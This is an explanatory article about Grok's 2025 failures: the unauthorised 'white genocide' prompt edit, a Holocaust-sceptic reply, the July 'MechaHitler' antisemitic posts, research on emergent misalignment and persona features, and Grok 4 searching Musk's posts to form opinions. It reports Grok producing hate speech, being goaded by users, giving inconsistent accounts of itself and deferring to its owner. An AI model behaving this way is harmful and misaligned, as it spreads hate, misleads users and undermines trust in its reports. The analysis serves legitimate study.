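The technical evidence supports xAI on the first point, that the prompt was the cause. Two computer scientists had suggested this in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* before the company confirmed it. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasoned that changing the weights would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech pointed out that clumsy fine-tuning can make a model apply a new pattern everywhere. He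 also recalled that Anthropic had once made a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, which it did by amplifying the parts of the network that represented the bridge. Both methods can produce irrelevant answers, but they take far more preparation than editing a text file, so Guzdial's argument about time is stronger than his argument about relevance.

Golbeck thought someone had "hard-coded" the response, because Grok kept making nearly identical points. The wording varied, and Grok even explained white genocide in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the Star Wars character, so the software can't have been pasting in a fixed paragraph. A standing instruction would account for both the repeated points and the varied wording.

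The only evidence that the edit was unauthorised is xAI's own statement. In it, xAI admitted that someone could change a prominent chatbot without a colleague's approval, and companies rarely invent such embarrassing admissions. But blaming one person protects everyone else, and xAI had also blamed one person in February for the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

Many people suspected Musk. He had previously accused South African politicians of "actively promoting white genocide." On 13 May he shared a video of white crosses along a road, each supposedly representing a murdered white farmer, and commented, "So many crosses." When users asked Grok about the video, it said the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Someone changed the prompt the next day. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy Theory*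 described this sequence and added that the time of the change, 3:15 a.m. in California, didn't rule him out, because he was in the Middle East with Trump and it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar.

This evidence shows a motive and an opportunity, but it doesn't connect Musk to the edit. Gizmodo said it had no proof, and suggested that employees might have seen Grok correcting their boss and wanted to help him. The subject was also in the news, because the United States had just admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees. If Musk did order the edit, calling it "unauthorized" was false or at least very strange, since he ran the company. xAI presumably has records of whose account made the change. But xAI investigated itself, and its owner had the most to lose if it found that he had ordered the edit.

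### The replies about the Holocaust

On Thursday 15 May a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave a figure of about six million, attributing it to records "often cited by mainstream sources", then said it was sceptical "without primary evidence, as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. Czopek still classed the answer as Holocaust denialism, and the US State Department's definition of denial includes gross minimisation of the number of victims. The six million figure is among the most thoroughly documented in modern history, so Grok was wrong to imply that primary evidence was lacking.

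Grok later blamed a "programming error" of 14 May, in which an unauthorised change had led it to question mainstream narratives. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributed the same explanation to xAI, but The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. The wording quoted in The Independent came from Grok, so it is no more reliable than Grok's other accounts of itself.

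The explanation is still plausible. The text Tufekci obtained instructed Grok to highlight "the need for more primary data" and to stay sceptical of mainstream narratives. Grok's answer about the Holocaust did both. If the text was real, an instruction about South Africa gave Grok a way of arguing that it could use against any well-established fact.

But the replies about South Africa had apparently stopped by Thursday, and if xAI had already restored the old prompt, the unauthorised one can't have caused an answer written later. The regular prompt, which included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority, may have caused it instead. By Sunday, however, presumably under that same prompt, Grok was giving the six million figure and calling it "widely corroborated by historians and institutions". The regular prompt may therefore have made such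 an answer possible without making it common.

### What xAI promised

IT-Online reproduced the three measures in xAI's statement:

- publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could "give feedback to every prompt change"
- extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review
- a monitoring team, working around the clock, for bad answers that automated systems miss

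Publishing the prompts on GitHub has been useful because GitHub keeps old versions of a file and marks what changed, so outsiders can see the exact wording and roughly when it changed. In July 2025 Willison, in *13 posts tagged “xai”*, linked to the lines xAI had just added to Grok 4's prompt, and he noticed when xAI later added three words to one of them.

But publication would probably not have exposed the edit of 14 May. xAI updated the public files by hand, so someone who skipped the review could also have skipped updating them, and the public would have kept seeing the unedited version while Grok used the edited one. The files show only the changes that people at xAI chose to publish, and they did not include a sentence that xAI blamed for the July failure.

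The published prompts also leave out much of what shapes an answer. Ratings, training examples and search results don't appear in a system prompt, and the files also omit the text that xAI apparently adds to API requests. The Decoder noted this problem in May 2025, because Grok's answer about who spreads misinformation had changed by April although xAI said that the prompt had not. If that was true, the change had a cause that no published prompt would reveal. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls.

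DiResta wanted companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to the news or an executive's wishes, and to keep audit trails of its outputs. In May such a trail would have preserved the replies that someone deleted. She also worried that publishing the prompts might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. xAI kept publishing them for a while even after the embarrassment of July 2025, then let the files go out of date. In July 2026 it included the prompts when it released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, but Willison found that it had uploaded everything at once, with no history of earlier changes.

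The promise of review addressed only unapproved edits, but xAI itself added the "politically incorrect" line in July. The press reported the line a day before the antisemitic posts began, and xAI withdrew it only after they had appeared. The monitoring team is harder to judge because xAI has not published how many bad answers the team catches or how quickly. The team did not prevent the July posts, and users were sharing screenshots of them before xAI took the bot offline.

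## July 2025: antisemitic posts and "MechaHitler"

In public replies on X on 8 July 2025, the @grok bot praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. Four days later the company blamed retired instructions that a software change had put back into the bot's input. If that explanation is right, the cause was text in the bot's input, as in May, but this time nobody at xAI had meant to add it.

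### From 4 July to 12 July

On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He did not say what the company had changed. Soon afterwards, a user asked Grok to explain a viral remark that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". Grok answered that Hollywood was full of propaganda and anti-white stereotypes, in a reply that Fast Company (2025) dates to Saturday. When another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, Grok named "Jewish executives". Gizmodo had reported the exchange by Sunday, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. eWeek noted that as recently as June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic.

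| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| Saturday 5 July | Grok replies about "subversive" themes in Hollywood |
| Sunday 6 July | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the system prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code change brings back the retired instructions |
| Tuesday 8 July | Grok praises Hitler; xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line and disables the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time |
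| Wednesday 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant"; xAI releases Grok 4 |
| Saturday 12 July | xAI apologises and turns the bot back on |

The retired instructions were active for about 16 hours. Czopek reported that shortly before the shutdown, Grok called its earlier posts an error by "an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. For a while the bot could reply only with images, and then it stopped replying altogether.

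### What Grok posted

Many of the posts concerned a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called the children killed in that month's Texas floods "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, Grok gave that name, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Neo-Nazis have long used "every damn time" to harass Jewish people online, according to Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025). Grok was also wrong about the woman. NPR found what appears to be the video from the screenshot on TikTok, dated 2021, four years before the floods.

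Users asked what the phrase meant, and Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. One then asked which twentieth-century figure was best suited to deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler and, when questioned further, described the methods of the Holocaust as effective. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies, some of them about a member of the public who then invited lawyers to sue X. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) also reported that Grok had praised Nick Fuentes, an American white nationalist.

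MechaHitler is a robotic Hitler from the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. *No Grok No*, a blog post published the day after the shutdown, traces Grok's use of the name to a trick question that asked it to choose between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew". Saying that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler therefore slightly exaggerates what it did at first, but it could have refused to choose, and it went on using the name.

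### xAI's account

xAI (2025) attributed the failure to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that assembles the model's input before the model runs. An update to that code added about a dozen old instructions to the input. Most were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. To find the ones responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which removal stops the unwanted behaviour. It identified three instructions:

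- tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct"
- understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them in the response
- reply "just like a human", and keep it engaging

xAI concluded that these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and strengthen whatever leaning the thread already had, including hate speech. It said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

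Some evidence fits the explanation that the retired instructions caused the posts. Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that users could still reach Grok in the private chat after xAI froze the public account. According to *No Grok No*, the private version had not misbehaved. If both versions ran on the same weights, the difference must have come from the text the model was given. Grok's wording also resembled the instructions, one of which described it as "maximally based" ("based" is slang for saying what one thinks without caring who objects). In a MechaHitler reply, Grok wrote of "maximum based output". This similarity is only a hint, since xAI had used the word about Grok before.

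In a reply about Hollywood, Grok blamed "Jewish executives" at least a day before the code change, so the retired instructions can't have caused that answer. The prompt edit of 6 July might have caused it, if xAI was using the new wording before publishing it. Whatever Musk was announcing on 4 July might also have caused it, as might the question itself, which invited the answer by assuming that a group was injecting subversive themes. The replies about Hollywood were milder than Tuesday's, and Grok partly attributed the claims to critics, but they still came close to a conspiracy theory that Grok had rejected in June.

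xAI's explanation also changed. On the evening of 8 July a statement on Grok's account promised to "update the model where training could be improved", which suggests a fault in the weights. By 12 July the company had ruled that out. The later account is more detailed and rests on tests, but xAI gave no results from those tests, and it did not say whether the "politically incorrect" line it had removed on Tuesday had contributed. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* blamed that line and the one about media bias, as did many others at the time.

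Several people doubted that a prompt could have such a large effect. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. *No Grok No* started from the presumption that fine-tuning was responsible. Both assessments were of the "politically incorrect" line, before xAI had disclosed the other lines. An instruction to copy the tone of a thread full of neo-Nazis is a much more plausible cause, so these doubts are weaker evidence against xAI's full account. The software engineer Sean Goedecke thought the posts were too extreme for any system prompt to produce. He thought training with human ratings was a likelier cause, though he expected that prompt changes had also played a part. His objection applies to the full account too, but he was guessing at the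 prompt's wording.

### "Too compliant", or unprompted?

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. Much of what happened supports this explanation. The Independent reported that users goaded the bot into writing "Heil Hitler". The question about a historical figure came from someone who had already seen what Grok was saying about Jews. A post on X can also contain text that is hidden from readers but not from the model, so a screenshot may leave out the instruction that produced a shocking reply.

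But the user who asked about the screenshot wanted only a name, and Grok added the remark about the surname on its own. It then brought up "Cindy Steinberg" unprompted in other posts, including one that invoked Hitler, according to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*. Messing accepted that manipulation contributed but thought it could not explain all the posts.

A retired instruction that Grok "must mention" any news or world event related to a post may account for some of the unprompted replies, although xAI didn't list it among the three. The floods and the Steinberg account were news that day, and if Grok applied the instruction loosely, it could have brought them up in many threads. This would be a weaker form of the topic insertion seen in May.

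Musk and xAI also assigned responsibility differently. When Musk called Grok "too compliant", he attributed the posts mainly to the users who had manipulated it. In its later apology, xAI acknowledged that its own software had instructed Grok to reflect the tone of whoever was talking to it, so Grok was following the company's instructions as well.

### Four ways to overshoot

Grok's posts on 8 July were an example of overshoot, in which a correction carries a model past the intended position into content its developer disowns. xAI wanted Grok to be less left-wing, but it deleted the posts and apologised for them. The commentator James Medlock argued that the posts reflected Musk's views, which would make them a success rather than an overshoot. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a chatbot calling itself MechaHitler did not serve Musk's interests or intentions, and the speed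 of the shutdown supports his view.

Four mechanisms could have carried Grok that far, and more than one was probably at work.

Grok may have been imitating the posts around it. A language model continues the text it is given, and on X much of that text comes from strangers. xAI's ablations indicate that the retired instructions strengthened this tendency. A user quoted in *No Grok No* noticed that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and search results. A well-known precedent is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which users got to praise Hitler in less than a day.

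*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025 and found milder forms of the same behaviour. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, as toxic. In most of these, a user had asked Grok to play a character or Grok had copied a user's hostile tone. For example, a user who asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok got a correct explanation full of swearing.

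The collection contains little information about 8 July itself. The researchers were sampling only about 150 conversations every six hours that month, which would give about 400 for the whole episode, and xAI had deleted many of the worst posts. The software recorded no identity attacks in seven months. Migliarini and colleagues therefore treat their toxicity rate as a minimum.

Imitation explains the replies to neo-Nazis best. It explains the answer about the screenshot only if the thread already contained jokes about Jewish surnames, which is possible but hard to check now.

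"Politically incorrect" can describe a joke about vegetarians, an unwelcome crime statistic or Holocaust denial. A developer may have the statistic in mind, but a model has learned the phrase from people who used it for all three. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes to Grok's prompt had apparently encouraged it to reproduce toxic text. When users objected, Grok replied with lines such as "truth ain't always comfy", which presented the offence as a sign of honesty.

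The 6 July instruction allowed only well-substantiated claims. The retired instruction about offending people had no such condition, and Grok received both on 8 July.

Other evidence suggests that the permissive line in Grok's prompt was not enough to cause the posts by itself, and probably did so only in combination with the instruction to match the thread. Grok 4 launched with a similar line, and the revised instructions that xAI published after the apology kept one too, now requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Yet the faults that xAI reported in Grok 4 that week were of a different kind.

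When a model's input suggests a particular character, the model tends to adopt the rest of that character's opinions and manner. In *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, Goedecke describes fine-tuning and the system prompt as ways of selecting a personality from those in the training text, and argues that a developer can't choose which traits come with it. MechaHitler is easy to imitate because a cartoon villain has a fixed voice. Each reply in that voice was also added to the thread, so it became part of the model's input for the next one.

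This describes the later MechaHitler posts well, but the name came from a user's question. Goedecke guessed that the system prompt mentioned Mecha-Hitler, but nothing in the instructions xAI disclosed supports that. The MechaHitler character probably made the episode worse after something else had started it.

**Weak safety training.** Developers normally fine-tune a chatbot to refuse this kind of request, whatever the tone of the thread. *No Grok No* expresses great confidence that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Messing said he would prevent hateful output in fine-tuning, or at least run a second model to catch it, and compared relying on the prompt to attaching an aeroplane's wings with duct tape. On 8 July xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech "before Grok posts on X", which suggests no adequate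 filter had been in place.

Nobody has published a test of the retired instructions on competing models, so the comparison is still an opinion. But Grok must have had some weakness of this kind, because instructions to be blunt and match the tone should not be enough to make a model with good safeguards recommend genocide.

These mechanisms can multiply one another's effects, so instructions that look innocuous individually could have caused the posts together. As an invented example, suppose the odds that Grok will praise Hitler in reply to a provocation are 1 to 10 million, and that each of three instructions multiplies those odds by 20. Any one instruction raises the odds to only 1 to 500,000, which a tester would probably not notice. If their effects are independent, all three together multiply the odds by 8,000, giving about one such reply in 1,250. If weaker safety training had left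 the starting odds at 1 to 100,000, the same three instructions would produce such a reply about 7 per cent of the time.

### Emergent misalignment

Many commentators connected the episode with a discovery from earlier in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The examples contained no politics or talk of harming anyone. Afterwards, about 20 per cent of the time, the model gave troubling answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise of Nazis, according to *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. A copy trained on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one kind of bad behaviour had led the model to behave badly in other areas.

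*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same faulty code as material for a security course. The effect seems to depend on the kind of person who would write the training answers. Someone would have to be malicious to slip a security hole into a stranger's program, but not to write the same code for a class.

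Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that persona inside the model. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. Training in every field produced broad misalignment. They defined this as malicious intent towards humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and measured it with 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice.

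They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Theirs had 2.1 million. They picked out 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and tested each by adding it to the model's activity as it ran:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one point in the text, v is the direction of the feature, and α sets the direction and strength of the change. A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down, without changing the model's weights. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in the training text, and turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Most of the others related to sarcasm or fiction.

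Later work on other models supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues turned up single features in four open models and got misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a shared "persona" component that was present before any bad training. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

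The harmful persona can vary with the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it can fully explain what the model does.

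These studies apply to Grok only by analogy, because the researchers changed a model's weights by fine-tuning or altered its activity directly. xAI says it changed only Grok's instructions. The comparison would be much closer if xAI had also been fine-tuning Grok on "politically incorrect" statements, as Musk had proposed in June, but there is no proof that it had.

The analogy is still useful, because the features that bad training strengthens exist before that training, and a prompt can activate them too. Wang and colleagues found that their "toxic persona" feature responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also cites research in which narrow examples placed in the prompt produced broad misalignment. But the five right-leaning examples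 that Graham and colleagues put in a prompt hardly changed GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects. Nobody outside xAI has looked for a villain feature in Grok.

The experiments also give mixed evidence on whether better safety training would have prevented Grok's behavior. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training, it became about as misaligned as the normal version. When they used reinforcement learning on a different model, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. Safety training may therefore protect against some causes of misalignment and not others. Neither experiment tested a change of instructions.

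In the laboratory, training the misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent, and training it on 120 correct health answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. xAI needed no training to fix Grok, if its account is right, because deleting the instructions restored the old behaviour.

### Does repositioning tend to overshoot?

Goedecke thinks Grok's failure reflects a general difficulty. OpenAI had wanted GPT-4o to make users feel good, and in April 2025 it accidentally released a version that endorsed their delusions. Google's black Nazis came from a correction for racial bias. In his view each company had pushed in a direction it wanted and gone too far. The general argument can be set out in five steps:

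1. A developer can't set a chatbot's politics directly. It can only push, using instructions, examples or ratings.
2. In the text the model learned from, the traits the developer wants often occur together with traits it doesn't want.
3. A push towards the wanted traits therefore makes the unwanted ones more likely.
4. The developer can test only a small part of what users will ask, so some unwanted behaviour gets through.
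5. Attempts to reposition a chatbot therefore tend to overshoot.

The opening premise is true of every method xAI has used. The claim about traits that occur together also has good support, since the villain features come from ordinary web text. That claim is about which opinions appear together in writing, not whether one logically leads to another. Goedecke's example is that a model in the 1980s would have associated Dungeons & Dragons with satanic sacrifice, because alarmed writers kept mentioning them together. In the same way, a model can associate conservative opinions with antisemitism even if a typical conservative does not.

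It is less certain that these associations lead to overshoot. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics, but the shift shrank when they mixed in ordinary assistant data. A commentator who posts as "roon", quoted in *No Grok No*, thought that thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions could move a model's politics properly, but expected a prompt alone to produce a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". On this view, overshoot comes from crude methods, and a patient developer can avoid it.

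Even a developer who takes the time to test a bot can miss rare failures. If one reply in 10,000 is appalling, a test of 1,000 questions will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. A bot that writes 100,000 replies a day will still produce about ten appalling ones daily, and users who want one can keep trying until they get it. xAI says it normally tests the bot against the kinds of people who use X before releasing a change. It has not said whether the code change of 7 July went through those tests.

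xAI's defenders have a good reply to the argument as a whole. Old code came back by accident, which can happen to any company with a large system. Two of the three lines that xAI blamed concerned tone and engagement and had no political content. Grok also offended in ways that nobody trying to move it to the right would expect, insulting Turkey's president and the country's founder. And it kept contradicting the right on other subjects. *No Grok No* notes that it still blamed deaths on Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service. A bot that copies whoever is talking to it will turn out badly on X, whatever its politics.

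That reply explains why the instructions came back, but not why they existed. Someone at xAI had told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", which fits Musk's long campaign against "woke" answers. Without that line, Grok might have copied the rude tone of a thread but not its content. It might also have repeated the content anyway, since neo-Nazis were supplying it.

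xAI could settle the disagreement by testing the prompt lines separately, and presumably it already has. It could give Grok the same threads with only the lines about tone, and then with only the line about offending people. If the tone lines alone produced praise of Hitler, this was mainly an engineering fault, but if the line about offending people was necessary, the attempt to change Grok's politics was part of the cause. xAI named all three lines as responsible, which suggests that each contributed, but it published no results for the individual lines.

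One episode could not establish a tendency, even if its result were clear. xAI changed Grok's prompt repeatedly that month, and most of the edits produced nothing that xAI apologised for. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a broad instruction to offend is risky, and much more so in a bot that also imitates the users around it.

### Consequences

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Earlier that year it had defended Musk when other Jewish groups criticised him. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's offensive comments about Polish politicians, Maginative reported. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on 9 July but gave no sign that Grok was the reason.

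Turkey went furthest in restricting Grok. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts on 9 July, after authorities said the posts insulted President Erdogan, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the order covered about 50 posts and made Turkey the first country to censor Grok. In September a Turkish court ordered a block on the whole @grok account, citing national security and public order. The block had not yet taken effect when Nazli reported the order in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (2025). The Turkish restrictions were not a response to the antisemitism. The government routinely blocks news sites, and it might have acted against even a polite chatbot that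 criticised the president.

xAI engineers deleted the retired instructions, rebuilt the system that had added them, and replayed the threads that had triggered Grok's posts. The new prompt also allowed Grok to ignore a user's restrictions when a political question forced a particular format or a partisan answer. That would cover many forced choices, though a question about whether to be MechaHitler is not really political.

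Within days, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" again. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found posts about the events of 8 July and sometimes gave that name. Goedecke had worried about this kind of loop, in which reports of Grok's outbursts would reach later versions through search or training and strengthen the association. Willison recorded that xAI had responded by 15 July by changing the prompt again.

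## Searching for Musk's views, and the effect of search on Grok's answers

In July 2025 Grok 4 got some of its political opinions by searching for them, as it had with the surname "MechaHitler". People who asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict could watch it look up Musk's posts on X before it answered. A search can therefore give a chatbot a stance that nobody wrote into its prompt. In October 2026 a study of American elections raised the possibility that most of Grok's political lean now came from its searches.

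### How a search can produce a stance

A model with search works in rounds. It reads the prompt and the question and writes a search query. Software runs the query and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then either searches again or answers. For a single search, the probability of a given answer is

p(answer) = Σ p(query) × p(results | query) × p(answer | query, results)

The sum covers every query the model might write and every set of results the search might return. The model's weights and the text in its context determine which query it writes and how it reasons from the results. The results depend on the search engine and what other people have published.

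Two models that reason in exactly the same way from what they read can still differ in how often they recommend a Republican, because they search for different topics. In an invented example, both recommend the Republican 90 per cent of the time after reading about crime and 30 per cent of the time after reading about health care. One model looks up crime in four races out of five and health care in the rest, so it recommends the Republican 78 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). The other does the reverse and recommends the Republican 42 per cent of the time.

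Outsiders can also influence the results. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website designed to influence what chatbots told voters. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited it in 22 per cent of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent (quoted in Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*). Claude at first relied on voter guides from non-profit organisations, but in the newspaper's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. The citations show that one person's writing can easily reach a model, but they don't prove that it changed the answers.

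xAI also supplies a source of its own, Grokipedia, which covers many of the same politicians as Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopaedias' biographies of 1,614 Democrats and Republicans. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's biography read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's, but this was true for only about half of Democrats. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians were further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative were further right. Republicans got no extra help in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. A chatbot that consulted Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia would therefore find different descriptions of many politicians, even if its developer had changed neither its prompt nor its weights.

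### The German election of February 2025

Grok's searches did not always favour Musk. In early 2025 he openly supported Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, in the parliamentary election campaign. Marina Adami, a journalist at Oxford's Reuters Institute, asked Grok 2 in English and German about the voting rules, the parties' policies and Musk's interventions. She put the same questions to Perplexity.ai, a search engine built on other companies' language models.

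Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* reports that the overwhelming majority of both chatbots' sources were official websites and news organisations, including Reuters, the BBC and the German public broadcasters DW and ZDF. Grok also cited Wikipedia several times, which Musk has repeatedly criticised. When Adami asked in English about immigration policy, four of the six X posts that Grok listed came from InfoMigrants, a news service for migrants. Some of the other posts it used were right-wing, and several were very critical of Musk. Adami found no bias in his favour.

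Grok did rely on a post by Musk in one answer, when Adami asked whether Musk was promoting the AfD. It cited his statement that the party was Germany's only hope. This was a good use of the source, because the question was about what Musk had written. His posts are much weaker evidence on whether to support Israel or the Palestinians.

In the test, Grok also made an error that search might have prevented. In English, it said that people a court had declared incapacitated could not vote, although Germany's Constitutional Court had struck down such a rule in 2019. Grok listed no sources for that answer, so it may have relied on its training. Perplexity.ai made much the same mistake after searching, because it relied on an outdated Wikipedia page.

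Adami stressed that this was an exploration, not academic research. Most of her questions asked for facts, and the findings don't show what Grok 2 would have done if she had asked for its opinion.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and the app showed users a version of those steps along with the searches. Within a day or so Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported, Israel or Palestine. According to Gizmodo, the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared on the screen. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel".

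Willison paid for an account and got the same behaviour on his first attempt (Willison 2025, *Grok*). The log began with a statement that Grok had no personal opinions and that a search might help with a controversial topic. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts, and Grok again answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quoted another user's log, which included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

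The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion, the First Amendment and American immigration policy. Grok did not search for Musk's views when someone asked for the best type of mango.

AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) gives two examples of how heavily Grok could rely on Musk's views. When asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok looked up Musk's latest posts and presented his opinion as its main response. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it studied the polls and then searched Musk's posts, but found no mention of the election in the recent ones. It instead used Musk's general outlook to judge a candidate, warning that policies of the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, could conflict with "Elon's vision".

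Grok did not cite Musk in most of AFP's tests, and it did not always search for his views when asked the question about Israel. One user saw it search for its own past statements instead, read 40 web pages and answer "Palestine".

The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches, ignored the request for a single word and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. This suggests that Grok searched for Musk's views when a user asked for its own opinion. That can't be the exact rule, though, because the question about Mars asked what "we" should do.

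It is harder to show that the searches changed the answers. Grok might have said "Israel" without seeing any of Musk's posts, and the user who got "Palestine" may have done so only because Grok's replies vary. A proper test would ask the same question many times, with Musk's posts replaced by ones that took the opposite side.

### xAI's explanation and the fix

To check whether xAI had told Grok to consult Musk's views, Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, though the prompt did include that month's instruction to distrust opinions in the media. The prompt also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to users who asked, which Willison took as a sign that xAI was not trying to hide them.

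Grok's answer to AFP was that looking for Musk's posts was not "a default or mandated step". Its descriptions of its own instructions are weak evidence, since it had given conflicting accounts in May. The search log is better evidence of what happened, because the software did run the query and fetch the posts. The text around the query may still be a made-up justification.

Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI gave almost the same explanation on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

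This fits the logs, but it doesn't explain why the model was inclined to agree with the company. The model may have learned from pretraining that spokespeople speak for their employers. Or xAI's raters may have rewarded answers that resembled Musk's views, without being told to. Comparing Grok 4 before and after fine-tuning would help separate these possibilities, but only xAI could do that.

xAI repaired the behaviour in two steps. By 13 July it had added a comment to the prompt saying that relying on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The comment, quoted by The Decoder, also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI evidently believed the tendency was in the model's weights. Two days later it added the "independent analysis" instruction, which told Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

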